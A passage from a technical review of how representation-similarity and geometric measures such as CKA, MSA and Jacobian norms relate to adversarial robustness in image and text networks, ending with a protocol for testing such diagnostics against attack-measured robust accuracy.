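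Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino used MSA and Procrustes to compare small networks that classify points in a square. Networks with small starting weights learned features suited to the task, while those with large starting weights stayed close to their random starting point. The two kinds were almost identical by Procrustes but had low similarity by MSA, mostly because of differences near the boundaries between classes. Differences there could well affect robustness, but the experiment did not include attacks on the networks.

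Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino also show that nonlinear CKA depends only on the two models' pullback metrics when the RBF kernel is very narrow and the samples are very dense. However, CKA averages the metrics before comparing them, which loses information about direction. For example, the layers (2x₁, 2x₂) and (2x₁, x₂/2) both score 0.8 against the layer (x₁, x₂). Samples of photographs are also far too sparse for this result to apply.

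MSA is hard to apply to images because it needs a well-described surface of inputs. For a ResNet-18, the researchers built a two-dimensional surface by blending three photographs with an image-generating network. Moving along such a surface gradually turns one picture into another, whereas an attacker would add faint patterns to a picture.

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani included a version of MSA in their layer-matching test, using a chosen family of directions instead of a surface. Its best accuracy was 39.9%, and with random directions it was close to chance. They call this a targeted control, not a full test of MSA. One likely reason for the poor result is that the formula uses only the largest and smallest λ, which can be the same for very different pairs of layers when there are many directions.

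### Total sensitivity

Principal distortions and MSA ignore the overall strength of a response. S-RAS includes it, but Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani also define a version that divides each matrix by the sum of its diagonal entries first, which removes it. Here is how the scores compare the layer (x₁, x₂) with two altered layers:

| Altered layer | S-RAS | S-RAS without total sensitivity | MSA |
|---|---|---|---|
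| (x₁, 10x₂) | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| (10x₁, 10x₂) | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

Neither treatment of the second layer is right in general. If smaller weights in the next layer cancel the scaling, the S-RAS of 0.01 is a false alarm. If the following weights are unchanged and the network's biases stay fixed, the model may have become much easier to attack, and a score of 1 doesn't reflect that. MSA also allows a different scaling factor at each input, so a layer can be a hundred times as sensitive as another around certain images and still have a similarity of 1.

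Dividing the margin's gradient g by the margin m avoids the false alarms, as it does when estimating the distance to the boundary. The matrix ggᵀ/m² also keeps the direction of the response. At the input (1, 0), its diagonal entries are 1 and 0 for model A, and 1 and 100 for model B. Both models are therefore equally sensitive to x₁, but only B responds to x₂.

### Choosing the family of changes

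A comparison can only reveal differences in sensitivity to the input changes it tests. Random directions don't favour the natural variation in images, but a small set of them covers very little of the input space. With 32 random directions in a 3,072-dimensional input space, a single sensitive direction appears at about a tenth of its true strength, because a typical direction lies almost entirely outside the space they span. With 768 random directions, it appears at about half.

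Using more directions does not always improve matching. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani used S-RAS to match recordings from the same area of the visual cortex in different mice, which had viewed striped patterns. The family's three coordinates were the orientation, spacing and position of the stripes. With all three, 45.8% of the matches were correct, but leaving out orientation raised this to 50.0%. Accounting for the measured noise had a larger effect. Without it, the three-coordinate score fell to 22.2%, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

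For robustness, the threat model should determine the family of directions. An attacker with a per-pixel limit can use any direction in pixel space, so a family of warps or principal components leaves out most attacks. The gradients of both models' margins at a sample of clean images would be a better starting point, because they include the directions in which each model is locally easiest to fool. A family built from model A's gradients alone could miss model B's weaknesses.

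## Cases where the measures rank the same models in opposite orders

Two studies from 2026 report that internal measures can rank the same trained networks in opposite orders. Rajput found that the model with the smallest Jacobian had the worst class layout. This reversal arises because the measures describe different properties. Ismalej and colleagues found that the networks that lost the least accuracy under attack had representations that moved the most, but this reversal mostly disappears when every network faces the same attacks.

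### A small transformer trained three ways

Rajput trained a small vision transformer with six blocks on CIFAR-10, starting from random weights. One version had standard training. Another had adversarial training with 20-step PGD and changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. A third had a penalty called Predictive Matching Hygiene (PMH), which adds the term

‖φ(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

to the loss, where φ is the representation and δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1. For small σ, the average of this term is about σ² times the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, so PMH reduces the response to all input directions without favouring any of them. A cap keeps the penalty below 30% of the task loss.

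| Measure | Standard | PGD | PMH |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA with the standard model | – | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 42.3 | 44.1 | 38.7 |
| Jacobian norm (Frobenius) | 34.58 | 2.99 | 8.08 |
| Class-layout ratio (TDI), clean images | 1.093 | 1.353 | 0.904 |

The PGD model ranks best of the three by Jacobian norm but worst by class-layout ratio, where PMH ranks first and the standard model second.

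Rajput concludes that CKA and intrinsic dimension both miss this disagreement. But intrinsic dimension ranks the models in the same order as the layout ratio, with PMH lowest and PGD highest. The differences are small and reported without error estimates, so the match may be due to chance. CKA doesn't rank the three models, because it measures only how similar the other two are to the standard one.

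The PGD model's high layout ratio is unlikely to be due to its starting weights. Its Jacobian norm and ratio are averages over three random seeds, and the ratio's standard deviation was 0.020, much smaller than the 0.26 gap between its ratio and the standard model's. The other models' values come from one seed each, but four PMH models trained with other noise settings had ratios between 0.858 and 0.937, all well below the standard model's 1.093.

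### What the class-layout ratio measures

The class-layout ratio is the mean distance between representations within a class, divided by the mean distance between class centres. Suppose a layer has one unit that outputs 0 and 2 for two cats, and 4 and 6 for two dogs. The distance within each class is 2, and the class centres, 1 and 5, are 4 apart, so the ratio is 2/4 = 0.5.

If the layer multiplies every value by 0.1, its Jacobian norm falls tenfold but the ratio is still 0.5. If the layer instead subtracts 1 from the values of all dogs and images close to them, the centres are only 3 apart and the ratio rises to 0.67, but the Jacobian at these four images doesn't change. The two measures can therefore change independently, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

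The ratio can also improve while each class spreads out. When Rajput fine-tuned a large ImageNet transformer with PMH, the mean distance within classes rose by 64%, from 41.1 to 67.4, but the ratio fell from 1.230 to 0.936. The distance between class centres must therefore have more than doubled.

Classes can be well separated even when the ratio is above 1. Suppose each class is a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 40 directions. Two random members of a class are about √80, or 8.9, apart. With a ratio of 1, two class centres are also 8.9 apart, and a boundary halfway between them is about 4.5 standard deviations from each centre. At the PGD model's ratio of 1.353, the boundary would be 3.3 standard deviations from each centre, so very few points would fall on the wrong side.

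Published TDI values are comparable only if they use the same definition, and the definition changed between versions of Rajput's paper. An earlier version defined TDI as the average squared movement of the representation under noise, divided by the representation's squared length, and said that the paper's theorem bounds exactly this quantity. By that definition, TDI would approach zero as the noise disappeared. The current version defines the reported values as class-layout ratios and says that they are not a substitute for movement under noise.

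### The theorem and its scope

Rajput's theorem explains why standard training can leave a representation sensitive to inputs that later prove unhelpful. In the motivating example, a hospital's scanner produces artefacts that happen to predict the diagnosis in the training data. A network trained on those data will use the artefacts and may fail at a hospital with a different scanner.

The theorem covers a simple model in which the label is

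y = s + ρn + random noise,

where s is the signal, n is the possible nuisance, and both are independent Gaussian variables. (The full version allows several of each.) The network has an encoder, which produces the representation, and a decoder, which turns it into a prediction. The argument has three steps:

1. With unlimited data, the prediction with the lowest squared error is s + ρn. Raising n by 1 must therefore raise the prediction by ρ.
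2. If the decoder stretches distances by a factor of at most L, the representation itself must move by at least ρ/L.
3. Gaussian input noise with standard deviation σ therefore moves the representation by a mean squared distance of at least about σ²ρ²/L², up to a constant that depends on the data distribution.

With ρ = 0.5 and L = 2, for example, the representation must move by at least 0.25 for each unit change in n. More data or a larger network would not remove this sensitivity, because it is part of the best prediction.

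The same argument applies to s, so the representation must respond to s as well. The theorem doesn't identify which inputs are harmful, and calling n a nuisance is a judgement about what will happen after training. If n is correlated with the label only because it is correlated with s, the theorem doesn't apply. Rajput proves the result only for this linear-Gaussian case with squared error and a limit on the decoder. The extension to other losses is qualitative, and the results for deep networks are experimental.

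The limit on the decoder, L, matters because a network can shrink its representation and compensate in the next layer. Rajput estimated L at about 1.40 for both the standard and PMH models, so a change in the decoder doesn't explain the difference between them. Rajput reports no estimate for the PGD model, so part of the fall in its Jacobian norm, from 34.58 to 2.99, could be a change of scale.

### Does the direction of the response explain the reversal?

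Rajput's explanation is that the Frobenius norm measures the size of a response but not its direction. PGD training reduces sensitivity in the direction an attacker would choose. It may not reduce sensitivity equally in other directions, so the remaining sensitivity can be concentrated in a few of them.

A layer's sensitivity depends on the direction in which its input changes. *The Matching Principle* (Rajput, 2026) accounts for this by weighting the pullback metric JᵀJ by the covariance matrix Σ of the expected input changes. The mean squared movement of the output is then approximately the trace of JᵀJΣ. Suppose one layer outputs (3x₁, 0.1x₂) and another outputs (x₁, x₂). Their Jacobian norms are 3.0 and 1.4, so the first layer appears more sensitive. But if only x₂ changes after training, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the first layer's output typically moves by 0.01 and the second's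 by 0.1, which reverses the ranking. *The Matching Principle* also warns that good results on a fixed set of test directions don't prove that a model is stable under the changes it will meet in use. In this example, testing only changes in x₁ would favour the second layer, even though the first is more stable when x₂ changes.

This explanation doesn't fit the clean layout ratio, which involves neither noise nor derivatives and so can't show whether a response has become concentrated. The squared Frobenius norm is the average response to small random noise over all directions. If the norm falls by a factor of 12, small random noise moves the representation about one-twelfth as far, whichever directions it remains sensitive to.

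The evidence that sensitivity is concentrated is also indirect. Rajput reports that the Jacobian norm divided by the layout ratio falls from about 32 in the standard model to 2.2 in the PGD model, but most of that drop comes from the fall in the norm itself. The Jacobian's singular values would show directly how evenly the sensitivity is spread.

### Layout and accuracy under noise

Adding noise to the test images reverses the order of the standard and PGD models. Without noise, the PGD model has the higher, and so worse, layout ratio, but by a noise standard deviation of 0.1 its ratio is lower than the standard model's. As the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.2, the ratio grows by 126% in the standard model, from 1.093 to 2.468, but by only about 44% in both the PMH and PGD models.

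Rajput also measured how well a linear classifier, or probe, could identify the class from the last block's representation. The table includes two more models. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) chooses small input changes to alter the model's output, then penalises the change in output. The "two-view" model processes two versions of each image, as PMH does, but has no matching penalty.

| Training | Clean layout ratio | Probe accuracy, clean | Probe accuracy, noise 0.1 | Share kept at 0.1 | Share kept at 0.2 |
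|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.093 | 68.2% | 52.4% | 0.768 | 0.520 |
| VAT | 1.276 | 78.75% | 67.6% | 0.858 | 0.710 |
| Two-view | 1.074 | 78.65% | 73.7% | 0.937 | 0.860 |
| PMH | 0.904 | 79.55% | 72.9% | 0.916 | 0.830 |
| PGD | 1.353 | 67.3% | 63.8% | 0.948 | 0.860 |

The PGD model has the worst clean layout but keeps the largest share of its accuracy at a noise level of 0.1, and it ties with the two-view model at 0.2. Because it starts from the lowest clean accuracy, it is still about nine percentage points less accurate than the PMH model at 0.1.

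The clean layout ratio doesn't predict accuracy reliably either. VAT has a worse ratio than standard training, but its probe is about 10 points more accurate on clean images and 15 points more accurate at a noise level of 0.1.

PMH models trained with noise of 0.05 and 0.20 had almost the same layout ratios on clean images, at 0.891 and 0.870, but their accuracies at a test noise of 0.2 were 46.08% and 69.05%. When Rajput calculated the ratio on images with that much noise, the values were further apart, at 1.824 and 1.402. So the ratio can be informative about noise robustness, but only when the images contain the relevant noise.

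### The missing attack result

None of these tests measures robust accuracy. Rajput did attack four of the models with FGSM, the single-step attack that changes every pixel by the full limit. The PGD model is not among them. Here are the results, with the models in order of Jacobian norm:

| Training | Jacobian norm | Clean layout ratio | Accuracy at 1/255 | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 4/255 |
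|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAT | 5.01 | 1.276 | 63.36% | 46.66% | 23.61% |
| PMH | 8.08 | 0.904 | 60.69% | 50.80% | 45.30% |
| Two-view | 13.09 | 1.074 | 57.86% | 48.79% | 44.69% |
| Standard | 34.58 | 1.093 | 47.29% | 45.41% | 44.50% |

The models' accuracy ranking exactly matches their ranking by Jacobian norm at 1/255, where the least sensitive model is the most accurate, and by layout ratio at 4/255. Derivatives describe small changes best, so it makes sense that the Jacobian norm better predicts accuracy under the weaker attack. The match with the layout ratio is less convincing because PMH, two-view and standard training are within one point of each other at 4/255, while Rajput found differences of about three points between repeated runs. Only VAT is clearly different, with much lower accuracy than the rest.

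The attack also looks too weak. The standard model loses 23 points of accuracy at a limit of 1/255 but fewer than three more as the limit rises to 4/255. A strong attack would normally keep finding more errors, because the higher limit allows every change the lower one does, along with many larger ones. A single step of fixed size can overshoot the changes that would cause those errors. Rajput attributes the standard model's result at 4/255 to its low clean accuracy, not to real robustness.

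The study therefore can't show whether the Jacobian norm or the layout ratio ranks the PGD model correctly. PGD training is designed to improve accuracy under attack, so the small Jacobian may well be the better indicator of robustness here. Running AutoAttack on the standard, PGD and PMH models would show which ranking is correct.

The evidence that CKA fails to reflect robustness is also limited. The PGD model's CKA with the standard model is 0.91 even though its Jacobian norm is 12 times smaller, which suggests that CKA can stay high when sensitivity changes greatly. But part of the fall in the norm could come from a change of scale, which CKA is meant to ignore. The CKA and intrinsic dimension values also come from the original experiment, and Rajput didn't recalculate them when repeating the other measurements, so the two sets of values may describe different trained copies of the models.

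The difference between CKA scores of 0.91 and 0.88 is hard to interpret without knowing the score for two standard models with different starting weights. High scores are also not typical of robust networks, since Cianfarani and colleagues found very low CKA between robust and ordinary ones. A study would need CKA scores and results under strong attacks from the same trained models to show that CKA fails to detect a difference in robustness.

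### When a stable representation is less accurate

In another of Rajput's experiments, the model whose representation moved less lost more accuracy. The experiment tested networks that locate body joints in photographs, with part of each image covered. The PMH model's representation had a drift score of 0.060, compared with 0.279 for the standard model. But as the covered share of the image rose from zero to 40%, the PMH model's accuracy fell from 39.7% to 29.1%, while the standard model's fell only from 42.5% to 41.3%.

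Rajput suggests that training against Gaussian noise didn't suit this kind of change, and that the standard model may have benefited from earlier training on partly covered images. More generally, a representation can be stable because it has lost information that the task needs. For example, a layer that gives the same output for every image is completely stable but useless for locating joints.

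Representations can also move by similar amounts in models with very different accuracy. On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.1 produced a drift score of 0.692 in a ResNet-18 with standard training and 0.699 in one trained with VAT, but the standard model was 40.04% accurate on the noisy images and the VAT model 65.17%. These scores don't show whether the representations moved towards another class.

### Movement in 48 digit networks

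Ismalej and colleagues studied a larger group of networks, 48 in total. All had the same simple architecture, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and learned to recognise handwritten digits from 1,000 MNIST images. The researchers trained three networks for each combination of three single-step attacks and five attack strengths, and three more with standard training.

They compared the last hidden layer's representations of 1,000 test images before and after each attack. They first reduced the 64 activations to three coordinates with M-PHATE, a method that tries to preserve both nearby groups and the overall arrangement. Two of their measures use the pairing between each image and its attacked version:

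- Normalised displacement is the mean distance between the clean and attacked representations of an image, divided by the median distance between two clean images.
- Neighbour recovery is the share of attacked images whose own clean version is among the ten nearest clean representations.

Neither measure counts classification errors. Suppose three clean images have one-dimensional representations of 0, 1 and 4, and the decision boundary is at 0.3. An attack that moves the first image from 0 to 0.4 changes its classification, although its own clean version is still the nearest, while one that moves the third image from 4 to 1.5 leaves its classification unchanged, although the nearest clean image is now the second.

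The L∞-trained networks had the smallest gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack on their own training attack, but their representations moved more than those of the other hardened networks at the three highest attack strengths. At those strengths, their average displacement across all three attacks was 0.095, 0.153 and 0.233, and their neighbour recovery fell from 0.77 to 0.55 and then 0.30.

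### Scoring every network on the same attacks

The rankings reverse because the accuracy gap uses only the attack each network was trained against, while the average displacement uses all three attacks. The L∞ attack in this study is also much weaker than the other two. At the highest strength, it changed images by an average Euclidean distance of 0.64, compared with 1.50 for the L2 attack and 2.63 for FGSM.

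The full accuracy results in Ismalej and colleagues' study make a fairer comparison possible. These are the accuracy gaps at the highest strength, in percentage points:

| Training | Gap on own attack | Gap under FGSM | Average gap over all three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 85.6 | 67.9 |
| Against L∞ | 17.3 | 72.1 | 52.0 |
| Against L2 | 39.8 | 41.2 | 31.6 |
| Against FGSM | 32.6 | 32.6 | 29.9 |

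On average across the three attacks, the L∞-trained networks lose far more accuracy than the other hardened networks, and the FGSM-trained networks lose the least. Ranking the networks by average displacement gives the same order. The two measures also agree under FGSM alone, as the earlier comparison of these networks showed.

The two measures agree if both use each network's own attack. Displacement is then 0.133 for the L∞-trained networks and 0.206 for the FGSM-trained ones, so the L∞-trained networks look better by both measures. That result is misleading because the L∞-trained networks had an easier test.

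Ismalej and colleagues recognise that the attacks differ in difficulty, and argue that geometric measures help because they treat every network equally across the attacks. But the comparison is fair because every network faces the same set of attacks, and accuracy can be measured on that set too. Displacement, like accuracy, also depends on which attacks are in the set.

The choice between the accuracy gap and robust accuracy can still change the order of the two best groups. Averaged over the three attacks, the L2-trained networks classify 58.1% of images correctly and the FGSM-trained networks 55.9%. The FGSM-trained networks have the smaller gap only because their clean accuracy is lower, at 85.9% compared with 89.7%. Displacement ranks the FGSM-trained networks as more robust, as the gap does. The FGSM-trained networks are more accurate under the FGSM attack, and the L2-trained networks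 are more accurate under the L2 attack.

### The effect of reducing 64 units to three

Another reversal appears under a single shared attack, and it depends on whether the measure uses the original activations or the three coordinates. Ismalej and colleagues also calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the whole cloud of clean representations with the whole cloud of attacked ones. It is zero when the clouds have the same distribution. These are the results for the L2 attack at the highest strength:

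| Training | Accuracy lost (points) | Squared MMD, 64 units | Squared MMD, three coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.1 | 0.0152 | 0.0206 |
| Against L∞ | 66.6 | 0.0065 | 0.0140 |
| Against FGSM | 47.0 | 0.0089 | 0.0076 |
| Against L2 | 39.8 | 0.0072 | 0.0076 |

Networks with a larger discrepancy lose more accuracy when the discrepancy is measured on three coordinates. When it is measured on all 64 units, the L∞-trained networks have the smallest discrepancy, although they lose much more accuracy than the other hardened networks. Their difference from the L2-trained networks is small compared with the variation between seeds, but the 64-unit discrepancy still doesn't show that the L∞-trained networks are more fragile.

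MMD can miss this kind of damage because it ignores which attacked image came from which clean one. If an attack swapped the positions of the 3s and the 8s, the clean and attacked clouds would be identical and MMD would be zero, even though the network would misclassify all of those images. Displacement and neighbour recovery would both detect the swap.

Neighbour recovery also depends heavily on the number of coordinates. At the second-highest strength, FGSM reduced the standard networks' accuracy to 29.6%. The share of attacked images that still had their own clean version among the ten nearest was 24.7% with three coordinates and 87.4% with all 64 units. Most attacked images were therefore close to their originals in the layer that the classifier uses, even though the networks misclassified most of them.

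M-PHATE may also affect how much movement the three coordinates show. It links each clean image to its attacked version, and the strength of the link depends on how far the attack moved that image relative to the average for the same network. If the attack moved every image in one network twice as far, these links would keep the same strength, which could hide part of the difference between networks. Displacement calculated directly from the 64 activations avoids this problem.

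## Testing a diagnostic against measured robustness

An internal measure is a useful diagnostic of robustness only if it agrees with robustness measured by attacks. Testing this requires models that have known, different levels of robustness but are otherwise similar. Most comparisons of internal measures have used a handful of models, which often also differed in architecture or clean accuracy.

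### The steps in order

1. Fix the threat model, such as all changes of at most 8/255 per pixel.
2. Attack every model with the same strong suite, such as AutoAttack, at several strengths, and record the robust accuracy at each.
3. Assemble a group of models that differ in robustness but share an architecture and have nearly the same clean accuracy. Add reruns of some of these models that differ only in random seed.
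4. Compute every diagnostic on the same inputs, with the same choice of layer and the same preprocessing for all models.
5. Check that the diagnostic orders the first group by robust accuracy and changes little between the reruns.

Testing at a single attack strength can hide differences between models. At 8/255, nearly all ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have a robust accuracy of 0%, so the results can't rank them, and at very small strengths most models are still close to their clean accuracy. Adding 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 gives more models an intermediate result. With 1,000 test images, a robust accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, although attacking the same images in every model makes the estimated differences between them more precise. The attacks must also be the same for every model, because scoring each network only on the attack used in its training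 reversed a ranking of digit classifiers.

Clean accuracy is hard to match because adversarial training usually lowers it. A practical approach is to start with a large pool of models and keep those whose clean accuracies are within about a percentage point of each other. *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) provides a pool of 1,344 CIFAR-10 models trained with different combinations of eight settings, including architecture, training method, batch size and data augmentation. Kim and colleagues measured robustness with ten-step PGD because AutoAttack would have taken too much computing time, so anyone reusing the pool should attack the selected models again.

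Some behaviour varies greatly with the random seed, even among models trained in the same way, so each rerun should also be attacked to measure its robustness. If a diagnostic differs between reruns, it may reflect a real difference in robustness.

Clean accuracy and accuracy under a short PGD attack are useful, simple baselines. Estimating a Jacobian takes about as long as running the short attack. If the Jacobian predicts AutoAttack accuracy no better than the short attack does, the attack is the simpler choice.

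### Sensitivity, specificity and rank correlation

Ding and colleagues evaluate similarity scores by their sensitivity and specificity. A score is sensitive if it responds to changes that affect a model's behaviour, and specific if it doesn't respond to other changes. In their tests on BERT, CKA lacked sensitivity and projection-weighted canonical correlation lacked specificity.

They then replace these pass-or-fail checks with a correlation:

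1. Collect representations from models that differ in some way, such as random seed.
2. Choose the model with the highest accuracy as the reference.
3. For each model, compute the distance between its representation and the reference's, and the difference between the two accuracies.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the distances and the accuracy differences.

A rank correlation compares only the order of the values in two lists. It is 1 if both lists have the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose the reference model has a robust accuracy of 60%, and three other models have 55%, 40% and 20%. If their distances from the reference are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the last two are in the wrong order, and Spearman's rank correlation between the distances and the gaps in accuracy is 0.5.

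The choice of reference matters because models can fail in different ways. Two inaccurate models may be further from each other than either is from an accurate one, so an inaccurate reference could make a good score look bad.

These are the average Spearman correlations for some of the tests:

| What varied | Difference in behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted canonical correlation |
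|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and number of deleted components, BERT | Accuracy of a linear sentiment classifier | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT | Accuracy on sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT | Accuracy on a test of antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT | Accuracy on a test of numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
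| Training seed, ResNet-14 | Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |

The last row comes closest to the protocol above. It covers 100 networks with the same architecture and almost the same clean accuracy (mean 90.2%, standard deviation 0.2 points). Ding and colleagues compared the networks' accuracy under 19 kinds of corruption. For individual corruptions, the correlation with Procrustes distance ranged from −0.23 for altered contrast to 0.17 for shot noise. This is good evidence that similarity on clean images doesn't predict average-case robustness among ordinary networks. The evidence is weaker for hardened networks, because all 100 had standard training and their accuracies may have varied too little to produce a strong correlation.

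The second row shows that representations of ordinary inputs can sometimes predict behaviour on unusual ones. The 100 fine-tuned models performed similarly on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. All three scores, computed only on ordinary sentences, predicted some of this variation. The correlation for CKA was 0.66 at layer 7 but 0.19 at layer 12, so researchers should choose the layer before seeing the results or report every layer.

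### The two kinds of ground truth in ReSi

*ReSi*, a larger benchmark by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), compares 24 similarity measures on six tests. It covers 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other).

Two of the benchmark's tests use a method called grounding by prediction. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten models that differed only in random seed. They checked whether pairs with less similar representations also differed more in accuracy or in their individual predictions. However, predictions may differ because of the final classifier rather than the representation.

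The other four tests use grounding by design, in which the researchers decide in advance which representations should be alike. In one test, they trained groups of models on labels randomised to different degrees. Another varied the shortcuts in the training data, a third varied the amount of data augmentation, and the last assumed that neighbouring layers are more alike than distant ones. This approach depends on training having changed the representations as intended. The researchers checked the models' validation performance, but that can't fully confirm what the models learned.

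In tests with groups of models, a measure should give higher similarity to pairs from the same group than to pairs from different groups. One score is the share of comparisons in which it does. Another is the area under the precision-recall curve when the measure is used to detect same-group pairs. This area is 1 if every same-group pair scores above every different-group pair. With four groups of five models, 40 of the 190 pairs are from the same group, so random similarity values would give an area of about 0.21.

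No measure was best for all three types of data. CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Nearest-neighbour Jaccard similarity was the best overall for images, and Procrustes distance consistently ranked in the top half.

The measure that scores best overall can still be a poor choice for a specific purpose. The augmentation test is the most closely related to robustness, because augmentation teaches a model to ignore changes that don't affect the label. These are the areas under the curve for one architecture and dataset of each type. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates two models' tables of pairwise distances between inputs.

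| Measure | ResNet-18, images | BERT, text | GraphSAGE, graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| CKA | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| RTD | 0.57 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

RTD separated the graph models perfectly but was the worst of the five measures for images and text. For the image models, RSA and CKA both did better than Jaccard similarity, even though Jaccard ranked higher overall.

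None of the six tests includes an attack, so researchers can't use the benchmark's rankings to choose a measure of adversarial robustness. But they could easily adapt its design by training five models at each of several adversarial training strengths, confirming with AutoAttack that the groups differ in robustness, and then calculating the same scores.

A similarity measure can separate groups of models without ranking them by robustness. In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) scored how well measures separate model families using d-prime, which is the gap between the average similarity within families and between families, divided by the typical standard deviation. If the averages are 0.90 and 0.80 and both standard deviations are 0.05, d-prime is 2. Across 35 vision models, d-prime was 3.95 for RSA, 3.03 for Procrustes alignment and 2.02 for linear regression from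 one representation to the other. But the families differed in architecture and in whether training used labels, so a high d-prime here is not evidence that a measure tracks robustness. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that only human intuition suggests such families should separate at all.

### Jacobian effective rank in 26 vision encoders

*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (Chung and Kim, 2026) is a good template for a robustness study, although Chung and Kim measured whether an image encoder binds shapes to positions rather than robustness.

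Each trial starts with an image of two coloured shapes, such as a red circle to the left of a green square. The test compares the encoder's representation of this image with its representations of four other images, all in different colours. Only one of the four has the circle on the left and the square on the right, and the encoder is correct if that image's representation is the most similar to the first. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

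Chung and Kim tested two types of statistic on the same 26 encoders. The first describes how representations of ordinary photographs are spread out. The second, Jacobian effective rank, describes how evenly an encoder's sensitivity is spread across input directions:

effective rank = (Σσ)² / Σσ²,

which is the participation ratio's formula with the Jacobian's singular values, σ, in place of variances. The earlier Jacobian with rows (3, 4) and (1, 2) has singular values of 5.46 and 0.37, so its effective rank is 1.13. For the encoders, the researchers estimated the singular values from 32 random directions at each of 100 images, which makes 32 the highest possible value.

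| Statistic | Correlation with binding accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participation ratio of the representations | 0.10 |
| Share of variance outside the largest component | 0.11 |
| The same share among each point's neighbours | 0.02 |
| Jacobian effective rank | 0.69 |

Several controls make this result more convincing. The effective rank of untrained copies of the encoders had a correlation of −0.16 with the trained encoders' binding accuracy, so architecture alone doesn't explain the result. After adjusting for the number of parameters, the correlation was still 0.54. Effective rank measured on random noise also predicted binding, with a correlation of 0.62, while statistics of the representations computed on the same noise did not. In a separate test on photographs, effective rank predicted how well 13 versions of CLIP chose between a correct caption and a subtly wrong one, again with a correlation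 of 0.69.

The main correlation still depends heavily on a few models. Only five of the 26 encoders scored above 25%, so most of the variation was among encoders that failed the task. The three best were all ResNet-50 networks with high effective rank, and without them the correlation falls to about 0.46. Chung and Kim caution that the sample includes only a few encoders for some training methods.

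Effective rank would need its own test before anyone used it to measure robustness. Like stable rank, it does not depend on the overall strength of a model's response.

### Small samples and clusters

A correlation from a few models can easily arise by chance. The usual threshold is a p-value below 0.05, which means that unrelated quantities would produce a correlation this strong less than 5% of the time. For n independent models, the correlation must exceed

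t / √(t² + n − 2),

where t is the cut-off from Student's t distribution, 2.78 for six models and 2.12 for 18.

| Number of models | Correlation needed for p below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.81 |
| 18 | 0.47 |
| 26 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.20 |

A correlation estimate can reach the threshold and still be imprecise. With six models and a correlation of 0.81, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.98. Even with the 18 networks in Salvatore and colleagues' study of perceptual manifolds, a correlation would have to be at least 0.47 in absolute value to reach the threshold.

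Retraining with different seeds doesn't solve this problem. Six training methods with three seeds each give 18 models, but if the seeds make little difference, there are only about six independent results, and the threshold is closer to 0.81 than to 0.47. Ding and colleagues point out that their p-values are invalid wherever models share a seed. They tested differences between scores only for the 100 independently fine-tuned models, which they resampled 2,000 times.

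Pairs of models are also not independent of one another. Ten models form 45 pairs, and each model appears in nine of them. In ReSi, a correlation of about 0.29 counts as significant for most measures, which would be the right threshold if the 45 pairs were independent. Chung and Kim used a Mantel test, which shuffles the models' labels thousands of times to see how often chance gives an equally strong correlation. Across their 325 pairs of encoders, differences in binding accuracy had a correlation of 0.01 with CKA distance and 0.14 with Procrustes distance, and neither was significant.

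Trying many diagnostics produces false positives. Ten diagnostics at 12 layers give 120 correlations, of which about six would have p-values below 0.05 even if none of the diagnostics predicted robustness. Choosing the best layer on one set of models and testing it on another avoids this.

Clusters of models can be even more misleading. Suppose four standard and four hardened models have these results:

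| Training | Jacobian norms | Robust accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29, 29, 31, 31 | 4%, 6%, 4%, 6% |
| Adversarial | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 49%, 51%, 49%, 51% |

The correlation between the norm and robust accuracy is −0.996 across all eight models but exactly zero within each group. The norm distinguishes the training methods but doesn't help in choosing between two hardened models.

Combining groups of models can also hide a real relationship. Kim and colleagues found this for the product of the Frobenius norms of a network's weight matrices. They used Kendall's rank correlation, the share of model pairs that two quantities rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.18 across all models but averaged 0.37 within a single architecture. The logarithm of the product is roughly 50 to 100 for ResNet-18 and 140 to 200 for WideResNet-28-10, so mixing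 the two obscures the trend. Boundary thickness, a measure related to the margin, had an overall correlation of −0.02 but a strong one among models with plain adversarial training. Researchers should therefore report correlations within each architecture and training method as well as overall.

The outcome in that study was the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images. Models with larger input gradients tended to have smaller gaps, with a correlation of −0.42. This doesn't mean that large gradients make a model robust, because a model that fails on every attacked image in both sets has a gap of zero, so a diagnostic of robustness has to be tested against robust accuracy.

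### What a diagnostic must capture

Some failures are easier to find with models built to have a known answer than with a correlation. Ding and colleagues suggest this kind of check for interpretability tools, for example by planting a backdoor in a model and seeing whether the tool reveals it. A diagnostic of robustness should capture or ignore the following:

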